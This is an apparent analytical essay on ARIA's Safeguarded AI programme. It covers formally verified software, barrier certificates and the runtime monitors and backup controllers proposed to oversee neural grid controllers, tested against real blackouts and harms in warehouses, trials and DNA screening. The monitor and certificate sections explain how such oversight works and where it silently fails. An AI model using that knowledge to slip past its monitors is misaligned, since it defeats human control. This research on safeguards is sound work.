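The programme has thus turned to the field it once passed over as already possible. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. He also chose software because it gives faster results, and he expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought.

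The precedent is HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Kathleen Fisher led it before she became ARIA's chief executive. Its researchers put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. HACMS is good evidence that verified software can resist intruders in a physical machine, but much weaker evidence that physical outcomes can be guaranteed.

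The main obstacle to more formal verification has been labour. According to ARIA's cybersecurity call, verifying seL4, which HACMS used, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA hopes that AI can do most of this work. It cites a benchmark in which ordinary language models were given 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs for them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, but on only 27% in Lean. Since the benchmark supplied the specifications, these figures don't measure whether the models could have written good ones.

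The £20 million call offers to fund three to six teams that will build verified components and one independent team that will attack them. They are to work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for review. ARIA wants the attackers because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit a real route of attack, and the hardware or software that a proof relies on may fail. ARIA has since kept the call open to new applicants, with quarterly reviews.

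ARIA's case for starting here depends on defining "pure cyber" narrowly, as operations carried out by sending bits through wires. The definition excludes misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers, physical side channels and social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). ARIA argues that the remaining attacks are limited and can in principle be fully described, so a defender who proves that the code stays within its specification leaves attackers no vulnerabilities to find.

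ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Most of the damage therefore involves a route that the proofs do not cover, and often a person. For example, an employee who gives her password to a convincing caller can let an attacker past a perfectly verified firewall. The earlier restriction to physical domains excluded persuasion because nobody could model it well enough, and the new boundary excludes it for much the same reason.

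### From correctness to consistency

Ammann also wants to extend the tools to scientific models of climate, epidemics, ecosystems and whole economies. Dalrymple's list already included climate and epidemics, but macroeconomic modelling is new. In these fields, she aims to make models easier to inspect, combine and use in important decisions, and does not propose to certify an AI system that acts on its own.

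The evidence in these fields is mixed and the causes are uncertain, so Ammann suggests that the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". She does not define the two terms further. In a power grid, correctness would presumably mean that a controller meets its specification relative to a model that engineers trust. Consistency is a weaker requirement, and a checker could test for it by confirming that the parts of a model do not contradict one another, that the units agree, or that the model fits the data it is supposed to fit.

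Such checks would catch mistakes. If households in an economic model spend more than sellers receive, the model fails to account for some of the money. If a government combined an epidemic model that assumes a lockdown with an electricity demand model that assumes full offices, a checker could detect the contradiction.

But two internally consistent models can make very different predictions. Suppose 100 people have an infection, and each infected person passes it on to an average of 0.8 others in one model and 1.3 in another. In the tenth round of transmission, the first model predicts about 11 new cases and the second about 1,400. Early data may not be good enough to rule out either model, so a minister who lifts restrictions based on the first has no guarantee that hospitals will cope. The methods can be applied to social and economic questions in this way, but there they produce a better-organised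 argument rather than a bound on harm.

### How much of the restriction remains?

Physical systems are still part of the plan. Ammann expects to move from software to embedded devices, and later to energy, transport and medical equipment. A typical physical system would have a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering the three together. But she defines cyber-physical applications as those in which software, data and decisions interact with "physical or operational processes", and "operational" is broad enough to include a hospital's triage workflow. She also does not repeat the seven criteria. She selects applications by their economic or social value and by how far they extend what formal methods can do, and the requirement about bias is gone.

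The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann has left open whether to hold another call for applications that year. Without another call, most of ARIA's new application money will go to software, where the guarantee covers what the code does, not whether anyone gets hurt. Safeguarded AI's first demonstrations came close to following the restriction, but the programme never adopted it as a principle and is now a poor example of it. The programme still favours systems whose behaviour people can describe completely, whether or not they are physical.

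## How would a guarantee for a power grid work, and what could break it?

ARIA dropped the second phase of its original applications work before anyone had built a gatekeeper for a power grid. We can still work through the steps from the physics to a certificate, and test the result against two large outages that officials have investigated in detail.

### What happens when a power station fails

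The heavy rotors in gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants spin in step. On a European grid they produce alternating current at about 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz), and this rate is the grid's frequency. When a power station disconnects, the other rotors briefly make up the missing power from their energy of motion. This slows them, and the frequency falls across the whole grid.

Let E be the energy stored in all the rotors at the normal frequency f₀. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at frequency f the rotors hold E(f/f₀)². If the grid is short of power by an amount P, the rotors lose energy at the rate P. For frequencies close to f₀, this gives a simple form of the swing equation:

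df/dt = −f₀P/2E

Engineers measure stored energy, E, in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s), and one GVA·s can supply a gigawatt for one second. If a 50 Hz grid with 200 GVA·s of stored energy loses 1 GW, its frequency first falls at 50 × 1/(2 × 200) = 0.125 Hz per second. Without any response, it would reach 49.5 Hz in four seconds.

Grid operators therefore pay power stations and batteries to raise their output automatically when the frequency drops. Suppose this extra output grows steadily and replaces the whole gigawatt after T seconds. The average shortfall until then is half a gigawatt, so the frequency falls by 0.125 × T/2 Hz and stays above 49.5 Hz only if T is less than eight seconds. Britain gave its "primary response" providers up to ten seconds, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the energy regulator. With T = 10, the frequency would bottom out at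 about 49.4 Hz. On real grids it falls somewhat less, because many motors draw less power as the frequency drops.

The speed of the fall also matters. Some older small generators have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes too quickly, because a rapid change can mean that their local network has been cut off from the main grid. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver et al., 2021) puts the British threshold at 0.125 Hz per second. The example grid is exactly at that limit, so a slightly larger loss would make small generators disconnect, which would increase the shortfall and make the frequency drop faster. The swing equation has no term for these relays, so a world model has to add them.

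### A specification for frequency

Britain's security standard requires the grid's frequency to stay at or above 49.5 Hz after a credible fault, or to return there within 60 seconds. A guarantee needs a formal version of this kind of requirement, possibly with a probability, for example: "After the sudden loss of any one source of up to 1,000 MW, the chance that the frequency leaves the 49.5 to 50.5 Hz range in the next minute is at most one in 10,000."

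If such losses happen 20 times a year, this limit permits one failure every 500 years on average, but it applies only to the disturbances on the list. If two power stations fail together, or a single loss exceeds 1,000 MW, no change in frequency, however large, would violate the specification.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can show that a grid stays safe even though a verifier cannot follow every possible future one by one. It assigns a number to every state of the grid. In the version without probabilities, the number is zero or less in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and it never rises over time under any of the modelled disturbances. Those disturbances therefore cannot take the grid from a starting state to an unsafe one.

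The probabilistic version uses a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next (which makes its values a supermartingale). The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B's initial value.

To see why, let p be this chance, and suppose we stop tracking B as soon as the grid becomes unsafe. B's average final value is then no higher than its starting value. The final value is at least 1 with probability p and at least 0 otherwise, so its average is at least p. The starting value must therefore be at least p too.

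Suppose a controller halves the frequency's distance from 50 Hz in 90% of seconds, but in the other 10% something goes wrong and the distance doubles. The grid starts 0.125 Hz too low, and a distance of 0.5 Hz is unsafe. If d is the distance in hertz, one suitable function is

B = (d/0.5)³

B equals 1 at the edge of the band. Halving d divides B by eight and doubling d multiplies it by eight, so after one second the average is (0.9/8 + 0.1 × 8)B, or about 0.91B. Because B falls on average and starts at (0.25)³ = 1/64, the chance of ever leaving the band is at most about 1.6%. This model is simple enough to solve exactly, and the true chance is 1/81, or about 1.2%, so the certificate slightly overstates the risk.

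If the distance really doubles in 15% of seconds, the true chance is about 3.1%, twice the certified bound. The checker would still accept the certificate because it checks the certificate only against the model.

Finding the right function is the hard part, especially when a grid has thousands of variables. In her 2026 thesis for the programme, Ammann doubts that anyone can find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable. She suggests training a second neural network to act as the certificate. ARIA is funding Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham to develop supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, a formal language that can express requirements such as "return above 49.5 Hz within 60 seconds".

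### A monitor and a backup

On a grid, the main controller, runtime monitor and backup controller would work together much like the robot shield. Before the main controller takes each action, the monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the frequency within the band afterwards. If it couldn't, the monitor immediately hands control to the backup.

The calculation needs a limit on how long the backup takes to respond. Suppose the backup does nothing for two seconds and then replaces all the missing power. At 0.125 Hz per second, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz in those two seconds, so the monitor has to hand over at 49.75 Hz or higher. If the frequency meter can be wrong by 0.01 Hz, that threshold rises to 49.76 Hz. But if the grid has lost 1.48 GW instead of 1 GW, the frequency falls by about 0.37 Hz in two seconds, and a handover at 49.76 Hz comes too late.

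A monitor can also compare measurements with the world model. If grid frequency falls by 0.185 Hz per second when the model allows at most 0.125, some assumption has failed and the certificate no longer applies. Operators would learn this within a second or so, but would have little time to act on it.

Safety engineers who distrust proofs about AI also recommend monitors and backups. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call guaranteed-safe AI speculative and consider it infeasible to understand a neural network well enough to rule out faults. They would surround the network with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means, so that the whole system needs only weak assumptions about the AI. For a grid, their design would probably be similar to one built by proponents of guaranteed-safe AI.

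They also warn that many disasters come from unexpected interactions between components that each work as required, often because designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. A certificate for the three-part controller has this weakness if its model leaves out the relays in other people's generators.

### What researchers have proved about neural controllers

Published results are still a long way from a certificate for a national grid. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to steady the frequency of a small grid with diesel generators and wind turbines. When the frequency drops, the network makes the turbines release some of the energy in their spinning rotors.

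The team first computed good responses to many sample disturbances. Each response kept the modelled frequency within a limit, using as little control effort as possible, and the network learned to imitate these responses. During training, it also had to satisfy a mathematical condition for stability. The condition requires a Lyapunov function, which resembles an energy that falls at every step until the system comes to rest:

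V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) < 0

Here x(k) is the state at step k. To get a condition that holds for all states, the team replaced each of the network's nonlinear functions with bounds on its output.

The proof concerns a linear model with four variables: the speed of the diesel generator, its mechanical power, its valve position and the speed of the turbine rotor. It shows that the modelled grid settles, but not how far the frequency deviates first. A grid's frequency can dip to 48 Hz and the grid can still be stable in this sense. The condition also has no term for a disturbance, so it describes only the recovery afterwards.

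Kamal and colleagues tested the frequency limits by simulation, on a detailed model of a grid with 33 nodes. By comparison, more than 250 units were offering capacity on the British grid on the day of the 2019 outage. In their abstract, they describe always keeping the frequency within its bounds, but in their list of contributions they claim only that it stays "close to predefined safety limits".

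Some researchers build networks whose output can only move in one direction as the frequency deviation grows, which guarantees stability near the normal operating point. Others use barrier functions during training to filter out dangerous actions.

In this field, "verification" can mean checking random samples rather than proving a result. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) describes a neural network that tests whether a power system is stable. The verification step draws random operating conditions that pass the test and looks for any that are unstable. If it finds any, it adds them to the training data. Otherwise, it checks a larger random sample. This is a sensible way to improve the test, but as with the robot arm's hundred trials, samples without a counterexample only put a limit on the error rate. They also provide little evidence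 about conditions that the sampling rarely or never produces, and large outages tend to begin in unusual conditions.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection equipment cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. Such strikes are routine, but within about a second the grid had lost more than 1,100 MW of generation, and the losses continued. *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by the grid operator National Grid ESO, largely agrees with Ofgem's investigation on the sequence of events. The table uses the lower estimates.

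| What the grid lost before automatic power cuts began | MW | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators whose relays reacted to the voltage disturbance | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station | 244 | 1,131 |
| Small generators whose relays reacted to the speed of the frequency fall | 350 | 1,481 |
| Unexplained drop in generation or rise in demand | 100 | 1,581 |
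| First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | 1,791 |
| Small generators that disconnected at 49 Hz | 200 | 1,991 |

National Grid ESO gives a total of 1,691 MW at this point because it leaves out the unexplained 100 MW and the small generators that disconnected at 49 Hz.

The operator was holding enough reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW. The frequency fell to 49.1 Hz, began to recover, and fell again when the gas turbine stopped. At 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers. That stopped the fall, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

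The specification was too narrow, because the security standard did not require the operator to prepare for the near-simultaneous loss of two large generators. The largest single risk that afternoon was a group of power stations whose output the operator had reduced to 969 MW to stay below the relay threshold. If the operator left no margin, the swing equation implies about 194 GVA·s of stored energy. Losing 1,131 MW would then make the frequency fall at about 0.146 Hz per second, enough to set off the relays.

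Ofgem took the preliminary view that the same lightning strike led to both plants' failures, even though nobody had found out why the steam turbine's speed sensors disagreed. A model that multiplies the two plants' chances of failing leaves out such a shared cause. If each plant had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing after a strike, the model would predict that both fail after one strike in a million. National Grid ESO described the double failure as extremely rare and unexpected, which would be right if the two failures were independent.

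A fault on both circuits of one line could also have exposed the gap, without any unlucky coincidence. Ofgem found that such a fault would have disconnected the 969 MW group along with many small generators, for a total loss of at least 1,600 MW. National Grid ESO did not believe the standard required it to cover losses of small generators, but it did so for some faults when the risk was higher or when it judged the cost worthwhile.

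The operator's model also had faults. The operator estimated how much demand contributed to inertia from eight events in 2016 and 2017, when both demand and inertia were higher. It also knew little about small generators. Ofgem estimated that 1,300 to 1,500 MW of these disconnected over the whole event, possibly more than the large plants lost. Some may have had manufacturers' settings that neither their owners nor the local network companies knew about. A verifier could have included these generators as an uncertain quantity only if someone had known to put them in the model.

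Equipment failed too. Hornsea's turbine controllers responded wrongly to a voltage disturbance and became unstable. The same instability had appeared about ten minutes earlier without reducing output, and the manufacturer had already proposed a software update for a related problem. A monitor that compared the wind farm's voltage behaviour with its model might have given a warning, but a grid frequency monitor could not have.

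Providers of primary response also delivered 17% less than they should have. In the simple model, if the grid loses a gigawatt and only 830 MW is replaced, the frequency keeps falling by about 0.02 Hz every second. A certificate that assumed full delivery would therefore have been unsound even for the loss it covered, although Ofgem did not think better delivery would have prevented the power cuts that day.

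Even the last-resort backup worked less well than its design suggests. Local network companies disconnected 892 MW of demand, but demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW. Ofgem infers that about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time. The cut was still large enough, but a certificate based on the 892 MW figure would have overstated the backup's effect by a factor of about two and a half.

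This failure would have violated a frequency-only specification, and frequency was the right quantity for the emergency equipment to act on. But the specification could have prevented the outage only if it had been combined with a longer list of disturbances and a model that included the small generators. A verifier would then have rejected the operating plan for that afternoon, and the operator would have had to buy more reserve or inertia. With the official list of disturbances, a certificate could have remained formally valid throughout the outage.

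### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with a voltage problem. Apart from brief local differences, frequency is the same across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without doing net work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power.

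An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, investigated the blackout. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, describes a morning of voltage swings and oscillations in power flow. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations, partly by switching in more lines and reducing exports to France. This left lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage, which was still within the operating range.

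A transformer near Granada then disconnected at 12:32:57, taking 355 MW of generation with it. Gouverneur (2025) reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that its overvoltage protection had tripped while the 400 kV transmission side was at 417.9 kV, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. About 19 seconds later, solar plants in Badajoz supplying around 725 MW disconnected. The last voltage readings there were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV. About 930 MW more disconnected almost immediately. By 12:33:18, Spain had lost 2.5 GW of generation.

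Each disconnection removed generators that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more generators. The lines to France and Morocco opened at 12:33:21, and the peninsula lost power. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

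A controller with a perfect guarantee for frequency would have had no reason to act while the voltage was rising. The frequency started to fall seriously only after generators began disconnecting, and by then the usual remedy, cutting demand, was the wrong one. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that automatic equipment began cutting off customers when the frequency reached 48 Hz. Cutting demand helps when generation is short, but it also unloads the lines, which raises the voltage. The Spanish government's investigation concluded that this may have made the surge worse, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. ENTSO-E says only that the power cuts could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage.

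Adding a voltage limit would help only if it were the right limit. A requirement to keep the transmission voltage below 435 kV would still have been met when the Granada transformer disconnected and, judging by the last readings, apparently also in Badajoz. Time thresholds can also hide a problem. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reproduces a chapter of the panel's report, notes that the Spanish voltage exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not breach any of its criteria either. The scale is meant for reporting, not control, but under a specification copied from it, Spain would have had no voltage violation before the collapse.

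The failure was mostly in the rules for controlling voltage. Renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 units at full output absorbs only 10 at half output, even if the voltage is already too high. EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, notes that Spain had for many years required these plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability. Conventional plants had to follow a reactive power target only 75% of the time, and faced no financial penalty for missing it.

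Some equipment was also at fault. ENTSO-E found that many generators' protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators had too little time to connect the rest.

It is less clear whether a better model would have helped. The evening before the blackout, a power plant in Andalusia became unavailable, and the operator replaced it overnight. Gouverneur reports that the next morning, the operator assessed the grid's security and decided that the plant didn't need to be replaced for the rest of the day. In ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel describes many interacting factors rather than a single cause, and says that the technology to address them is already available.

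### What a voltage guarantee would have to include

The swing equation has no variable for voltage, so a better proof about frequency would not close this gap. A model that could have exposed the danger in Spain would need the voltage at each node, including the local networks that connect solar and wind farms to the grid. It would also need every generator's disconnection setting and how much reactive power equipment could absorb within seconds. This model would be much larger than the four-variable model in the proof by Kamal and colleagues, and its values would jump whenever a relay acts.

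The specification would also have to change. It could require the voltage measured at each generator to stay a certain margin away from the level at which that generator disconnects. The backup controller would need a different response for each kind of emergency, since shedding load can rescue a grid with too little generation but harm one with too much voltage.

Formal methods might provide some of their value earlier and with less work than this. Meyer-Tien reports that Spain allowed its transmission grid to run at up to 435 kV, yet some generators could disconnect at 435 kV and others at 440 kV. Someone who wrote both rules in the same formal language could have used a checker to find, without simulating the grid, that the grid could be within its limits while generators were free to disconnect.

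## Which harms in grids, logistics and medicine does a physical specification miss?

A grid controller can keep frequency and voltage within their limits by disconnecting customers, which may be the right choice when generation runs short. A certificate can confirm that the grid stays stable, but it doesn't cover who loses power, for how long, or how a night without heating affects them.

### Texas, February 2021

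In February 2021, a winter storm knocked out much of Texas's power supply just as people turned up their heating. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, ordered local utilities to disconnect customers, and the grid did not collapse. The emergency response worked when measured by grid frequency alone, but millions of people lost their heating, some for days.

The state's final count was 246 deaths in 77 counties (Insurance Journal, 2022). Hypothermia killed 161 people, 125 of them aged 60 or over. Another 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for example when dialysis or an oxygen supply stopped, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning. A further 22 died on dangerous roads, and the rest died in fires or from injuries such as falls. A grid controller could have done little about the road deaths, but heating and power would probably have prevented many of the others.

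Even deaths are hard to count. After the February 2021 winter storm, the state health department, Texas DSHS (2021), included a death only if a medical certifier had verified its link to the storm. It classed 148 deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible, according to Texas Public Radio (2022). The Texas Tribune (2022) reports that when the official count was still 151, BuzzFeed estimated the true number at four or five times that, or roughly 600 to 750. Anyone who specifies that a controller must keep expected deaths below a limit has to decide which deaths to count.

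*Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* provides some evidence about which areas lost power. It covers the 786 census tracts of Harris County, which includes Houston. In 106 of them, activity fell so low that the researchers inferred a severe outage. The median household income in these tracts was $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county. The median share of Black residents was 20%, compared with 12%, and the median share of Hispanic residents was 44%, compared with 38%, though this last difference passes only a looser statistical test.

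Low activity is an indirect sign of an outage, since people also stay at home when roads are icy. One county also can't represent the whole state. The pattern could arise without anyone singling out poor areas. If a utility spares every circuit that serves a hospital, the homes on those circuits keep their heating too, and people who live elsewhere lose power.

Almost none of these deaths would have counted under the do-nothing comparison in ARIA's first thesis, because without any disconnections the whole grid might have lost power.

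### The price of a lost megawatt-hour

Grid planners already put a price on power cuts using the value of lost load, the estimated cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they wanted but did not get. Economists estimate it by asking people in surveys what they would pay to avoid a power cut or accept as compensation for one, or by dividing a business's output by the electricity it uses. In February 2021, Texas used $9,000 per megawatt-hour, which was also its cap on wholesale prices.

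Planners use the cost of each megawatt-hour of power cuts to decide how much protection to buy. Suppose extra reserve costs $5 million a year and would prevent 1,000 megawatt-hours of cuts. At $9,000 per megawatt-hour, the cuts would cost $9 million, so the reserve is worth buying. At $4,000, it isn't worth buying because the cuts would cost only $4 million.

A single price for unserved electricity does not reflect large differences between customers. A home oxygen machine that draws 300 watts uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day. At $9,000 per megawatt-hour, or $9 per kilowatt-hour, a day without it costs about $65, the same as a day without a pool pump of equal power. The price also does not reflect how long each home is without power. If every home uses one kilowatt, cutting off 10,000 homes for 12 hours costs $1.08 million, and so does cutting off 40,000 homes for three hours, because both leave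 120 megawatt-hours unserved. But a house without heating for three hours gets chilly, while after 12 hours of hard frost it can be dangerous for an elderly person.

Planners could vary the price with what each household would pay, but poorer households can pay less. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, and $9,000 is right for a household on Harris County's median income, the figure for the hardest-hit tracts would be about $6,500. A controller that minimised the total value of lost load would then disconnect the poorer tracts first.

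In general, such a controller minimises

w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₙEₙ

where Eᵢ is the energy that area i goes without and wᵢ is the weight on each megawatt-hour there. A verifier can prove that a schedule minimises this sum whatever the weights are. Equal weights, weights by income and extra weight for homes with medical equipment can each put different people in the dark, and the physics of the grid gives no reason to prefer one.

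### Work rates in warehouses

Logistics software determines where goods go and often how fast people have to move them. Suppose an AI system sets the work rate in a warehouse where every robot has a shield that limits contact energy. The shields keep the robots from hitting anyone too hard, but a worker who lifts several hundred boxes an hour can still injure her back.

In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that Amazon's workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in the rest of the industry in each of the past seven years. The two figures are compatible because Amazon is large enough to raise the average. If a company employs 40% of an industry's workers and has twice the injury rate of the rest, its rate is only 43% above the industry average.

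The committee's staff blamed the pace of work, citing an internal Amazon study that linked speed to injuries. Amazon rejected the report and disputed the study's conclusion. Comparing companies can't settle the matter, since warehouses differ in the goods they handle, the machines they use, how many of their staff are new and how carefully they record injuries. Ergonomists have formulas for safe lifting that account for frequency. But strain can build up over months, so researchers can't find the threshold by pressing an instrument against a volunteer until it hurts, as they did for the robot standard.

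Even with perfect data, whether a specification detects a rise in injuries depends on the denominator it uses. US regulators express injury rates per 200,000 hours, about what 100 full-time workers do in a year. If each worker handles 300 items an hour, together they handle 60 million items in that time, and six injuries would be one per 10 million items. If the company raises the rate to 400 items an hour and injuries rise to seven, each worker's risk goes up by a sixth. But a specification that limits injuries per item would register an improvement, because there would be only one injury per 11.4 million items.

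Other harms would not appear in any injury count. The same system may log every pause, warn people who fall behind and recommend whom to dismiss. If managers dismiss the slowest 50 of 1,000 workers every quarter, the others learn to skip breaks and stop deciding for themselves how to do the work. The injury rate might even fall, because the dismissed workers will include people already slowed by back pain.

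In its October 2024 call for sociotechnical research, issued under Dalrymple, ARIA asked how to mitigate unemployment caused by successful automation and suggested insurance for particular sectors or occupations as one possibility. Insurance could replace some of a worker's income, but it wouldn't change how the system treats her while she is still employed.

### Bioreactors, trials and DNA orders

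In her 2026 thesis for the programme, Ammann lists bioreactor tuning and clinical-trial optimisation under the same heading, although they are very different problems to specify.

Bioreactors probably suit a physical specification as well as anything in biology. A bioreactor is a vessel in which living cells make a product such as an ingredient for a drug or vaccine. A controller can keep the temperature, acidity and oxygen within the ranges that the cells tolerate, and stop a batch when toxic by-products exceed a limit. Sensors or laboratory tests can measure all of these. If someone tests each batch before release, a breach of these limits spoils the batch without hurting a patient.

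Someone still has to decide which patients the toxicity limit should protect. For endotoxin, a bacterial contaminant that causes fever, the usual limit for injected drugs is 5 units per kilogram of body weight per hour. If a vial containing 100 units is injected within an hour, a 70-kilogram adult receives 1.4 units per kilogram, well within the limit, but a 3.5-kilogram newborn receives almost 29 units per kilogram.

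The rules of a clinical trial spread risk between groups of people much more directly. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients in a trial get a new drug and, unknown to the doctors, 15% of patients die with the drug and 20% die without it. Halfway through, the doctors could stop the trial and give the remaining 500 patients whichever treatment looks better so far. This would prevent about 11 deaths among those patients on average. But with 250 patients in each group, there is a 7% chance that the worse treatment looks better, compared with just under 2% at the end of the full trial. If 100,000 later patients get whichever treatment looked better, stopping early would cause about 260 more deaths among them on average. Stopping early would save lives overall if there were fewer than about 4,000 later patients.

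A specification that limits deaths among participants in a clinical trial favours stopping early if the treatment seems to work, while one that also counts later patients usually favours continuing. Real trials tend to stop early for this reason only when the evidence is very strong, which is a compromise between the interests of participants and later patients.

Enrolment rules can shift risk in a similar way. Suppose a side effect harms 1% of people with healthy kidneys and 4% of people with kidney disease, and the specification allows 2%. A planner can meet the limit by enrolling only people with healthy kidneys. If half the eventual users have kidney disease, the drug will harm 2.5% of users.

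The harm from synthetic DNA depends on what the customer does with it. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker can order the same toxin gene and receive chemically identical DNA. A machine that makes exactly the ordered sequence, without contamination, meets a product specification in both cases. Many synthesis companies therefore compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

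Suppose one DNA order in 100,000 is malicious, and screening flags 99% of malicious orders and 1% of legitimate ones. It would then flag about 1,000 legitimate orders for each malicious one. A stricter screen would catch more attackers but delay more research, including work on vaccines. Measuring the DNA more precisely does not improve this trade-off.

### ARIA's work on risk preferences

ARIA recognised that somebody has to make such choices and that the people affected should have a say. Dalrymple's call offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. According to ARIA's list of the six teams it chose, Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications that people reach through deliberation. Markus Brill leads a team that uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into a collective decision. ARIA also planned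 to spend £1 million evaluating the societal impacts of Safeguarded AI, with a call around late 2026, but its programme page lists only the cybersecurity call as open.

One question in the 2024 call was how to find out which "societal risk curve" people would accept. These curves, common in nuclear power and aviation, set a maximum frequency F for accidents that kill N or more people. A limit of F = 0.01/N per year allows accidents with ten or more deaths once every 1,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more once every 10,000. A public that especially fears large disasters could instead choose F = 0.1/N², which allows the same frequency for ten or more deaths but only once every 100,000 years for 100 or more.

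The curve counts only fatalities, so it leaves out lost jobs and cold nights that kill no one, as well as how the risk is distributed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Starr's distinction between societal risk and individual risk, which often conflict. If a city of a million people expects one death a year and everyone shares the risk equally, each resident faces an annual risk of one in a million. If the risk falls entirely on a district of 10,000, each person there faces a risk of one in 10,000, but the city's curve can be the same.

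Two papers from 2026 acknowledge ARIA's support, and both are about combining preferences people already have. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) ask whether some random mix of options would be acceptable to everyone. Each person has a private score for every option and a lowest average score they will accept, and only answers yes or no to a proposed mix. In one example, no single option satisfies all three people, but everyone accepts a mix that uses the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time. Their algorithms either find such a mix or prove that none exists.

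Sometimes no compromise satisfies everyone. In the simplest case, two people each want a different option at least 60% of the time. Two districts could be in this position if each insisted that the other take at least 60% of the power cuts. Choo and colleagues consider this result useful because designers then know they need new options, such as more generation, and can stop looking for a compromise.

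The number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of people, so a city would have to work through representatives. The method also judges a random mix by its average, but a family left without heating may not care that the draw was fair.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study which options a society should permit. One of their examples is which dispatch actions an autonomous grid may take without human approval. They don't require unanimity, but they argue that an option should be ruled out if too few people approve of it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

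The approval-weighted veto core, the rule they favour for the first two principles, lets a group block an option that all its members disapprove of. The group's size divided by the number of people who approve of the option must exceed the share of options that at least one member does not prefer to it. Out of 100 people, 20 can block the quarter of the options they all like least even if the other 80 approve, since 20/80 is a quarter. An option needs approval from at least half of the people to pass.

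Dong and colleagues tested several voting rules on existing data, including a survey in which 301 people said what should count when hospitals allocate kidneys. They used the survey to generate 60 elections, each with 100 hypothetical recipients. Simple majority approval violated their standard of minority protection in 37 of the 60. A rule based only on minority vetoes accepted recipients approved by less than half the voters in all 60, and the least popular recipient it accepted typically had 8% approval. The approval-weighted rule avoided both failures in every election.

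### Four plans and a blackout

Such a rule can fail in a grid emergency. Suppose a city has four districts with 25 voters each, and the operator has four plans, each of which cuts off a different district. Everyone approves of the three plans that spare their own district. Under majority rule all four plans pass, with 75% approval. Under the approval-weighted rule all four fail. The district that a plan cuts off prefers the other three plans, which are three quarters of the options. The remaining quarter is less than the ratio of opponents to supporters, which is 25/75, or a third. The controller would then have no permitted action when it must act.

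Better design could not remove this flaw. Dong and colleagues cite the economist Hervé Moulin's proof that if a rule must always leave at least one option, no group can have more veto power than its share of the population. The approval-weighted rule gives minorities slightly more than that, so it must sometimes block every option.

If a fifth option is added, a total blackout that everybody disapproves of and ranks last, each district prefers only three of the five options to its own cut. The remaining share is then 40%, which is more than a third, so all four plans pass. Adding an option that nobody wants changes the verdict on all the others, so whoever writes the list has a good deal of power over the result.

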